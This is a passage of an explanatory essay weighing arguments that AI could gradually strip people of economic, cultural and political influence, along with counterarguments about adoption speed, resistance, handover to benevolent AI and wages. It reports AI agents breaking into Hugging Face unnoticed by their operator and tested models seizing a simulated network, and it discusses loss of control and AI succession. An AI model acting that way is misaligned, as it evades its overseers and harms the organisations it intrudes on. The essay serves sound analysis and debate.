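The notes praise it and connect it with work. On their account, culture has had to take forms that keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that constraint disappears once human labour is obsolete.

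An early example of an idea spreading between AI models is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining. Moltbook isn't a clearer example, because people were steering so many of its agents. So far, there is little evidence that ideas can thrive without people to spread them.

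Speed is a separate problem that arises even if people remain the audience. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and online radicalisation. AI could test thousands of versions of a message and find the most persuasive one long before people learned to resist it. Avoiding AI may also become harder. AI companions offer more patience than most friends can. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids it will miss more of what others are talking about.

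### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

States depend on people for money, force and administration. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers historically encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. If most revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken, as it arguably has in some states funded by oil.

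Even a totalitarian ruler needs human guards, and a government's dependence on soldiers and police limits what it can do. It can't treat the population they come from too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Civil servants have a less visible form of this power, since they decide how to apply the law in individual cases.

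AI could remove these restraints while improving public services. Crime and petty corruption might fall, so many citizens would welcome the change. Governments would also fear falling behind rival states that automate faster. An AI system under a government's control does not build its own power base or object out of conscience. Good security can make the loss of relevance worse here, because a system that is safe from intruders will also reliably carry out a cruel order.

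The best reason for calling lost relevance the deeper danger is that AI could remove a limit on how badly states and economies treat people. Both have done terrible things even while they depended on people, but that dependence gave people some influence over them, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

### Remedies that move the burden

The fifth claim is that trouble in the economy, culture or the state makes trouble in the other two more likely. One might hope that each would instead help correct the others, because governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. If wages disappeared, for example, a state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income.

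The coffee drinker would then be a customer again. But she would depend on payments from a state that used to depend on her taxes. The state would gain economic influence over her and she would lose hers over it, at a time when it also needs fewer soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy would then serve people only as long as the state does. They see the same difficulty when a government protects people from manipulative AI content, since it gains power over what they can say and read. Similarly, giving voters more direct control over the government leaves it more exposed to whatever is influencing the voters.

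People without wages are still better off with state payments, but the payments need some protection that does not depend on the recipients' usefulness.

A harder objection is that mutual reinforcement should prevent decline. If the first claim is true, the economy, culture and the state are all in fairly good condition now, so their influence on one another ought to keep them that way. A working democracy can repair a bad labour market, and citizens with secure incomes can defend democracy.

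The authors answer partly that these connections can do harm as well as good. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence the law and public attitudes, and states have used their control of information to justify seizing property. The authors add that repairing one system can shift the burden to another, and that the incentive to replace people affects the economy, culture and the state at the same time, so none of them can be relied on to stay sound enough to repair the others.

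Neutral connections would spread improvements as readily as damage, and governments and public opinion did eventually turn against smoking. The argument therefore rests mainly on the shared incentive to replace people being stronger than the reasons to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues list many such incentives but do not measure them against people's resistance. They expect resistance, but argue that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profits on lobbying and persuasion, while those who hold back will lose ground to those who don't. This is plausible for a single firm or a small country, but less clearly true of a large group of countries acting together, especially if they act while their citizens still have influence, which may at least buy time.

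### Steering less, or going without

The sixth claim is that people would end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
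|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People live well on shares or state payments, while AI makes more of the decisions | People can't afford necessities such as food, or can't find them on sale |
| **Culture** | Human art may flourish, but AI produces and selects most of what people see | People can't understand the culture around them, and it may actively harm them |
| **State** | Services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write and explain the law | People live under rules they can't follow and can't resist a hostile state |

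Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, because output would be rising and crime might be falling. The paper compares its cultural form to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now use modern tools to reach wider audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states. It describes such an outcome as an enormous loss even if nobody becomes poorer, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. 80,000 Hours is less sure. It says some versions might look like a utopia run by benevolent AI, and its list of arguments against treating the problem as pressing includes the view that disempowerment wouldn't be a catastrophe.

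### Does lost influence lead to extinction?

Kulveit and colleagues go further and say that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", because it would be global and permanent and because human flourishing takes a lot of resources. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. As people's share of spending shrank, companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Entertainment could be almost free while food became unaffordable. The paper quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of an "additional 50% chance" of extinction through a gradual handover of control. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die in the decade after that.

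However, keeping people alive would cost little compared with the output of a very rich economy. If output grew tenfold at today's prices, everything people now consume would cost at most a tenth of it. The point about land and energy is a partial answer to this, because the supply of land does not grow with output and its price could rise much faster than people's incomes.

But somebody or something still has to want the land for another purpose. If AI does what its owners want, the owners will presumably want food, and they can afford it. Most other people might lose all their influence, and some might lose their livelihoods, but the result would be power concentrated in a few people. Extinction requires humans to lose control over resources altogether.

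The paper gives some reasons to expect this. AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise it, and some systems might in effect own themselves. The paper also cites an argument that owning capital is poor protection during rapid growth, because the English landed aristocracy started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution. However, the aristocrats did not starve, and they lost power to other people, so their history is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

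The step to extinction is therefore the weakest in the argument. It becomes more credible if AI pursues goals that no owner chose, as in Christiano's and Critch's scenarios, but then the danger depends on whether AI does what people want. Without that assumption, the argument still supports the claim that most people would suffer a serious and possibly permanent loss of influence. That would be worse than the attacks security agencies count each year, but not worse than the sudden takeover Soares fears.

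## The case that people will stay needed

People will lose their relevance only if AI takes over nearly everything they are needed for and they let it happen. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will take over that much. They expect the change to take decades and to leave people with plenty of work, a lot of it controlling AI. Jedlička doubts that people would let it happen quietly.

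### Why a better model changes little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society but object to treating it as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers improve methods, companies turn the methods into products, early users try the products, and finally organisations, laws and norms adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. A power plant owner, for example, might get a very capable model on the day of its release, but she would still need a control-room product that rarely fails, staff who can tell when it does, and a regulator willing to let the plant run with fewer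 engineers. A better model would speed up only some of this.

The main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners first put electric generators where their steam engines had been, which didn't work well. The benefits came once they had rearranged the whole building around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan retold this story in his July 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that the last stage, adaptation, had not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI agents early.

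Some of the evidence for slow adoption is getting old. In 2025 the two pointed out in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. That was before most of today's agents existed. Radiology is a better example because it has held up for longer. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. A decade later, the journalist Derek Thompson reported that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising.

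However, slow adoption does not rule out gradual disempowerment. A benefits office that replaces its officers over forty years ends up with as few as one that replaces them over four. The extra time gives people more chance to change course, but they will stay needed only if there is still something for them to do at the end.

### Controlling AI as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most future work will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. They compare this to the industrial revolution, which also changed what almost everyone meant by work. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan explained why he expects some work to remain. He argued that people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to write down as a task, but they do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. For instance, AI might check every figure on a benefits claim while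 an officer works out why the claimant's papers contradict each other.

The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that people moved to brain work when machines took over muscle work, and that it isn't clear where they would go if machines took over brain work too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few tasks are like chess, where raw computation lets AI far outperform people. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because such teams, using simple tools, are already nearly as accurate as possible.

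Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes human tools, so better AI also makes people more capable. Their answer is good on what people can achieve with AI but weaker on whether people would be needed, because if the AI forecasts just as well alone, nobody has a reason to pay the human forecaster.

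A job overseeing AI also doesn't guarantee control over it. An officer who approves 500 AI decisions a day, with no time to read them, hardly affects any outcome. Real checks cost more than nominal ones, so competition discourages them unless the law requires them of everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and the part about people keeping real control is mostly a prescription.

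They also thought in 2025 that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such control would be enough. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also counts against their view, since OpenAI lost track of what its own agents were doing. They could reply that OpenAI's staff saw warnings and failed to act, which is an ordinary failure that can be fixed in ordinary ways. That seems fair, but control then depends on running organisations well under pressure, which people often find hard.

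### AI that builds AI

The view has an important exception: recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs a better successor, which designs a better one again, without needing people. In 2025 Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that its arrival would not break the usual pattern, although he and Kapoor conceded in a footnote that it would make them more likely to be wrong. At the start of the 2026 keynote, he said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

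AI companies' own work is therefore the place to look for trouble. In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. It was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The share at the top level of its scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still 0%.

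Narayanan wrote his September note in response. He argued that delegating tasks is several steps away from automating a whole process, from faster progress, and from recursive self-improvement. A year earlier, many people expected software engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point and still need engineers. These teams deliver software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. His group's tests had found that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in research, but he left this out of his argument because new models might soon overcome these weaknesses.

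One step in his argument now looks weaker, because delegation may have led to faster progress after all. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) describes a November study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which had extensive access to Anthropic. METR found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic also told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster, which could explain much of the improvement.

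Doubling the speed of progress also falls far short of an intelligence explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He wrote before METR's study appeared, and he warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

AI companies are probably the easiest places to adopt AI. Their staff build the tools, understand them and need no regulator's permission to use them, so Anthropic's 26% is weak evidence about hospitals or benefits offices. But a company that lets AI lead a quarter of its research within six months has changed its habits much faster than the factory owners did. Progress in the laboratory might also ease the limits on how fast AI spreads elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI must learn each field by working in it, so each advance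 has to wait until the previous one has spread. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions the counterargument that AI superhuman at programming might have picked up general skills that carry over to other fields with little feedback.

Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it gives people points at which they can oversee the process. He proposes regulating the closed loop itself, which he thinks would be better than limiting computing power. Hyperdimensional's author, who works at OpenAI, worries that fear of self-improvement will lead to bad laws, but also wants the law to keep people in practical control of AI development. Both expect people to remain important, but they still want rules to ensure this inside the laboratories.

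### People who notice and object

Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes things worse, as Kasirzadeh's scenario does. He thinks this comes from treating technology as the cause of change and society as what it changes. When the paper mentions revolt, it assumes that AI-enhanced security forces would hold off a revolution.

People have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent protests include hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, which demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

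How people explain their situation matters too. If the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, people will still direct their anger at AI. Jedlička imagines two opposing camps, one of people whose incomes depend on AI, perhaps joined by those attached to AI companions, and the other of people who have lost work or freedom to AI. The two camps could compromise or enter open conflict.

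He also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers and might limit the loss, the Chinese state can control both the technology and what people hear about it, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. Early choices can persist for a long time, as happened after Britain settled a commercial fight over the width of railway tracks with a law in 1846.

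His own concept is the "social singularity". The older term "technological singularity" refers to a point at which AI progress runs away. A social singularity would be the point at which people's expectation of such AI changes how companies develop it or governments control it, possibly before it exists. Predicting runaway AI might therefore help prevent it.

Something like this may have begun in 2026. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) describes a month in which leaders and researchers at AI companies publicly warned about losing control, and some called for a coordinated slowdown. By Jedlička's definition, such calls count only if they change what companies or governments do. Expectations can also make the loss of control more likely. Narayanan said in his keynote that many people in Silicon Valley were trying to get rich before their skills became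 worthless. If enough people stop learning skills because they expect this, fewer will be able to control AI.

### Can resistance work if resisters lose?

The English machine-breakers did not stop the machines. Workers later gained votes and better conditions, but they did so while factories still needed them, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. A writers' strike likewise puts pressure on studios because they need scripts. Past resistance is therefore good evidence that people will resist AI, but weaker evidence that they will succeed once employers can manage without them.

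A single studio that promises to use only human writers has a harder time competing. If a contract or law covers the whole industry, no domestic studio gains by switching to AI, and writers stay relevant as long as the rule lasts. The 1846 railway law worked similarly. So resistance seems most useful when it also binds competitors, and least useful when a group simply withdraws.

The same is true of countries. A government can keep human officers deciding benefits claims, at some cost, because no foreign office competes for the claimants. Keeping people would be much harder in an export industry or an army. A country might therefore preserve much human relevance in its courts, schools and public offices while losing it in the industries that pay for them.

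Jedlička doesn't claim that people would win. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power and permanently set a society's course, and that a gradual loss could continue for a long time before any open conflict. His critique is convincing against the idea that the loss would go smoothly, but it gives much less reason to think that people will still be needed after the conflict.

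### What follows for regulation

Slow adoption protects workers, but it doesn't slow attackers, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), a reply to Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justify unusual powers, such as stopping companies from releasing models.

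To counter misuse, they propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This could include using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying people who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that nonproliferation is the wrong main strategy beyond a couple of years.

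Those who argue that people will stay needed take comfort from earlier software that searches for security flaws automatically. It has been superhuman at that one task for years and anyone can download it, yet defenders gained from it because they had deeper access to their own systems. The comparison has become less reassuring because people still had to exploit the flaws those tools found, whereas the models that AISI tested in December 2026 went on to take over a whole simulated network.

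Resilience also needs capable governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested", although procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for the kind of coordination they recommend. They still prefer repairing ordinary policymaking to emergency powers, which they think would keep growing with each new technology.

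Narayanan's remedies for lost relevance depend on the same institutions. In his World Bank slides, he recommends training workers and protecting a free press and fair labour markets, and warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments. On this view, both worries are problems for regulators, courts and public budgets, so there is no need to decide which is deeper. Security is more urgent only because attackers adopt AI faster than employers do.

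This is a sensible way to divide attention if institutions keep responding to people during the decades that adaptation takes. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions respond to people mainly because they need them, then early in those decades governments would have to write the rules that keep people in control.

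## The case for accepting a smaller human role

Rules that keep people in control are justified only if losing control would be bad. Some writers doubt that it would be, for three reasons that don't depend on each other. Some think people would be better off if nobody needed their work. Others would hand government to a benevolent AI because they expect the alternatives to be worse. Still others think AI may come to matter morally as much as people do, so its gains could outweigh people's losses.

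Suppose the power plant's owner replaced the engineer with AI years ago, and she now has a large income for life, good health and plenty of friends. An AI governs her country. She can write to it, but nothing she and her neighbours say, sign or refuse to do changes any public decision. This is the most comfortable form of relative disempowerment, and people disagree about what, if anything, is missing from her life.

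*Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly*, a Czech article in Respekt, describes a similar bargain for a whole country. Americans can press a red button that makes China far richer and more advanced than the United States. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and long, luxurious lives, perhaps without having to work, but they can never take control back. Many people would hesitate, though partly because they distrust China. The engineer's ruler means her well, so her case isolates the loss of influence.

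### Jobs that nobody has to do

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always notice, and that societies should hasten human obsolescence at work. He applies this even to people who enjoy their jobs. The book opens with the claim that human obsolescence is "imminent", which he later described to Mason, in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia*, as "a little bit of rhetorical hyperbole". He meant that people are becoming less useful for changing the world.

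Danaher is much less optimistic about automating the rest of life. He thinks the technology can block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention and manipulate them. It can also turn them into "moral patients", who receive good things passively and bring nothing about. For example, if AI finds the cure for a disease, a researcher who spent her life looking for it benefits from the discovery without having made it.

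In *Automation and Utopia*, John Danaher considers two responses to the loss of human relevance. One is for people to fuse with machines, which might restore some of their relevance. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects this because it would make people too dependent on technology and keep them working. He prefers the other, virtual worlds in which people devote themselves to games. According to Vector's review, he expects this life to protect human agency, stability and a meaningful link to the real world, among other things.

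Games address the worry about achievement fairly well. A person who wins a hard game of chess without a program's help has still won it, even though the program would have played better. But achieving something in a game doesn't give people control over what the game depends on. Someone or something else would maintain the infrastructure behind Danaher's virtual worlds, so the engineer could achieve a great deal inside them and have no say over whether they stayed open.

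In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) goes further and imagines a "solved world", in which people have safely built AI that is superhuman at nearly all tasks and govern it well. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs people to do jobs, from deep redundancy, in which people have no practical reason to make an effort at anything. The engineer's early retirement is shallow redundancy. If she takes up running, learns Portuguese and helps to raise her grandson, her efforts still produce fitness, fluency and a happier child. In deep redundancy, tiny machines could condition her body while she slept, and an AI could put Portuguese directly into her brain.

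Even raising a child might not require a human relative. Arena Magazine's review of Bostrom's book describes an AI nanny that is emotionally responsive and even "flawed in all the right ways". If a child would do better with the nanny, a relative who insists on raising the child herself leaves the child somewhat worse off. The reviewer concludes from Bostrom that many activities people think they value for their own sake lose their appeal once human involvement no longer helps.

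Games can replace achievement more easily than they can replace being needed. The engineer used to know that homes would go dark if she and her colleagues did their work badly, and no score in a game matters to other people in that way. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Handing over humanity*, finding almost no satisfying answer to how people could remain useful to one another.

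One reply is that people value being wanted as well as being needed. A boy may want his grandmother at his football match even though an AI would coach him better, because he wants her company. Being needed can also be a burden, as when someone can't leave a sick relative alone for an evening. This reply seems right about families and friends, but it doesn't help much with governments and employers, who never wanted people for companionship. Being needed by them was mainly a form of protection. If an engineer can no longer strike effectively because AI can do her work, her grandson's affection won't restore that protection.

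### Handing government to a benevolent AI

In an essay published in November 2026, when she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, Teslo writes that many people there see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities. A man building AI at one of the big companies had told her that once AI was superhuman at nearly all tasks, he could see no future except permanent rule by it. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. This is one writer's account of private conversations, so it can't establish how common the view is.

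Other accounts point the same way but have their own weaknesses. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture, the company's Dean Ball describes a widespread but mostly whispered or unspoken expectation that human primacy will end. He was giving his own views. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think people will and should hand over authority to AI safely. Anthropic disputed this, and its rivals have an obvious interest in the story.

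Scott Alexander has openly defended accepting a smaller human role, in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He calls this position "handoverism" and distinguishes it from successionism, which he opposes and takes to mean AI killing people or overriding their interests. He regards the state as a service provider. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, people would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. On this view, people lack nothing as long as the services are good.

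Alexander shares with Kulveit and colleagues the premise that officials can't become tyrants because they need workers and soldiers, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Once AI replaces the soldiers, whoever commands the AI can stage a coup, and if several officials have to approve each order, they can stage one together. He would therefore make the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group, which would already give AI a good deal of control.

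In one of his bolder proposals, an AI runs for president. He imagines a candidate that can't lie, wants nothing for itself and is closer to the voter's opinions than any human rival. In another, each citizen trains an AI representative to vote as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours for negotiation, and she can overrule it whenever she likes. In the most extreme version, which Teslo quotes, people ask a fully aligned, godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Only that version clearly leaves the engineer in the same position. She could vote against an AI president at the next election, and a personal representative might give her more influence than she ever had as a busy voter.

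Philosophers in the republican tradition think people governed by an AI can lack freedom even if all its decisions are excellent. Under Philip Pettit's definition, people are free only if no one has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, whether or not that power is used. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this definition to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent governor dominates citizens who can't effectively contest its decisions. Sparrow (2024), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, compares such citizens to pets, which remain pets however kind their owners are.

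Legitimacy is a related problem. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), authority is legitimate when a community of relative equals grants it conditionally. If everyone considered an AI's judgement superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist it, so people would defer blindly and lose part of the basis of their self-respect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied wanting a handover to AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that autocrats have always promised better or faster decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI".

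One reply is that most people have little influence now. That is true of individuals, and the engineer's vote almost certainly never decided an election. But she could join a union, a party or a protest, and some of these won. Under the AI, no group's support would make a difference. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2025) replies to Sparrow that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. Someone could accept Pettit's definition and still think that better health and safety are worth losing some freedom. It is harder to justify making that trade for other people, or for later generations who can't reverse it.

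Self-government also gives people a way to correct mistakes. Suppose the AI closes every school because children learn more from tutoring at home, and ten years later the engineer notices that her grandson and his friends can't settle a quarrel without asking a machine. In a democracy, parents could vote out the government, but she can only write to the AI. Alexander's imagined candidate is humble and consults those wiser than itself, so it would probably listen, and it might correct most errors faster than elections do. But if it is wrong about what makes a good childhood, it will use the same mistaken view to judge her letter.

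People could keep the power to dismiss the AI, but *Cognitive Comparability* warns that a large gap in ability threatens this power too. Alexander's most extreme version avoids the problem by assuming that people have first satisfied themselves that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could do that. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so AI companies are not close to vouching for a far more capable AI.

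Human rulers make irreversible mistakes as well. Alexander thinks that if politics keeps degenerating at its recent rate for fifty more years, it will probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation. His case rests on a comparison with human rule, so it depends on what other options exist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI companies know handover is a bad solution but have no better one. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. The man who spoke to Teslo ruled out that option because he thought nobody could stop superintelligent AI from being built. If he is wrong, the case for handover is much weaker.

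### Successors that may matter too

A smaller human role might also be acceptable for reasons mostly unrelated to what people gain. When Kulveit and colleagues posted a summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* online, one reader compared people to the aristocracy in the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost power relative to everyone else, but the economy was growing, so they didn't necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. AI with its own goals could also become more powerful while trading peacefully with people. If AI systems matter morally, their gains count too. The reader added that people accept children growing up to pursue their own goals, provided they do so peacefully and lawfully. The reader thought AI might deserve the same treatment.

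Another commenter asked what people could offer in trade once AI did nearly everything better. The reader answered that they could offer property, such as land and investments, and that the law would protect it, just as it already protects each person from the much greater combined power of everyone else. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who make and enforce the law need its protection themselves. AI systems might want property law for their dealings with one another and still exclude people from it, just as human property law has never given chimpanzees title to their forests.

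The argument also depends on whether AI systems matter morally, which most philosophers approach by asking whether they are sentient. Because no agreement on that is in sight, *Artificial Persons* (2026) proposes asking instead whether AI systems could be persons. Persons would be owed more than merely sentient beings are, perhaps including a political voice. For someone who accepts this, the description of the engineer's life omits the crucial fact of whether the AI systems around her have lives of their own that are going well. Losing her influence might matter little if billions of them do, but if none does, she lost it only for the sake of people's comfort.

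Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, thinks that AI or technologically augmented humans will succeed people whether or not anyone approves. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument: humanity has no single government or shared plan, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

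The last step is open to doubt, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. But AI might outdo people by a much wider margin than people outdo one another. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that succession will happen. Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He counts designed intelligence as a fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and thinks people can choose to see AI as their offspring. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace succession with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

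Patel accepted all four steps, but kinship didn't reassure him as it did Sutton. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that people would be alarmed to hand power to a generation of them. He wanted people to give AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then added the condition that change should be voluntary. The engineer's case doesn't meet that condition, because nobody asked whether she agreed and she had no way to decline. The condition is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable.

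Some people go much further than accepting peaceful decline. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes writers such as Faggella, who opposes human torment and destruction but accepts that digital species may replace humanity, from more extreme groups, including one that tried to found a religion around an AI godhead. Teslo has overheard people say that everyone could disappear as long as something better took their place. The comparison with the aristocracy does not support these views, because it relies on people continuing to live well.

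Ball rejects succession outright. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that people are entitled to stay in control because they built civilisation, and that AI may at most join a "human conversation". The article criticises him for not explaining what makes human rule good. His appeal to history is also weak because aristocrats could point to what their ancestors had built. People have a better claim to govern themselves than to govern every other being that might matter.

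### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the word "superhuman" misdescribes people. At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that AI is "dark inside" and that calling it superhuman devalues human agency. If she is right, AI successors would have no lives to enjoy, and an AI ruler might serve people reliably but couldn't care about them.

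If "superhuman" means only that AI outperforms people at a task, it doesn't imply that the AI is conscious. Vallor describes AI as tools that answer the questions people choose to ask, which fits the AI of 2024 better than the agents of 2026, although breaking into a company doesn't show that an agent feels anything. The plant's owner could replace the engineer with a system that feels nothing, so Vallor's objection doesn't make the loss of relevance less likely. The objection matters more to whether people would agree to hand over decisions. Citizens who think an AI is better at drafting budgets may still want to decide what the money is for, but they may let the AI decide that too if they think it is better than they are in every way that counts.

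## Does human work keep its value?

The power plant's engineer could still have paid work even if AI were better than her at everything. People often hire others to do things they could do better themselves. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals. For the same reason, AI that is superhuman at nearly all tasks might still leave people plenty to do. Economists disagree more about what that work would pay. If it didn't cover the engineer's food and rent, it would give her little security and even less influence.

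### Worse at everything and still hired

The investor's choice illustrates comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when everyone does the work for which they give up the least. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the hour. Smith says only that her time would be worth much less in any other job, so suppose she would produce $50 as an engineer.

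| | Value as a doctor | Value as an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI, one unit of computing** | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| **Human doctor, one hour** | $200 | $50 |

If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does the engineering, their work is worth $1,050 in total. If they swap, it is worth $2,200. The AI is five times as good at the appointment, but seeing the patient would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work for $1,000 of medical work, so the patient sees the human doctor.

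This works only because computing is limited. With a second unit of computing and no engineering left to do, the AI would take the appointment too. Smith replies that a society with that much AI would always find something more valuable for it to do, and would be so rich that it could pay people well. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

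When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only called high wages possible, if something limits AI without limiting people. Many readers had taken this as a promise. A shortage of chips would meet his condition, but a shortage of energy or land would not, because people need those too. Horses could still pull carts after the motor car arrived, but cities had more profitable uses for the land under the stables. Smith therefore favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need, which puts him closer to his critics than the essay's title suggests.

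### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett replied to arguments like Smith's in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He accepts that people would have a comparative advantage in something. Almost anyone can find a job by accepting low enough pay, but the principle of comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain from trading, and the gain may be too small to buy enough food.

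Barnett expects low pay because adding AGI to an economy is like adding a huge number of workers. He starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows, unless capital or technology grows too.

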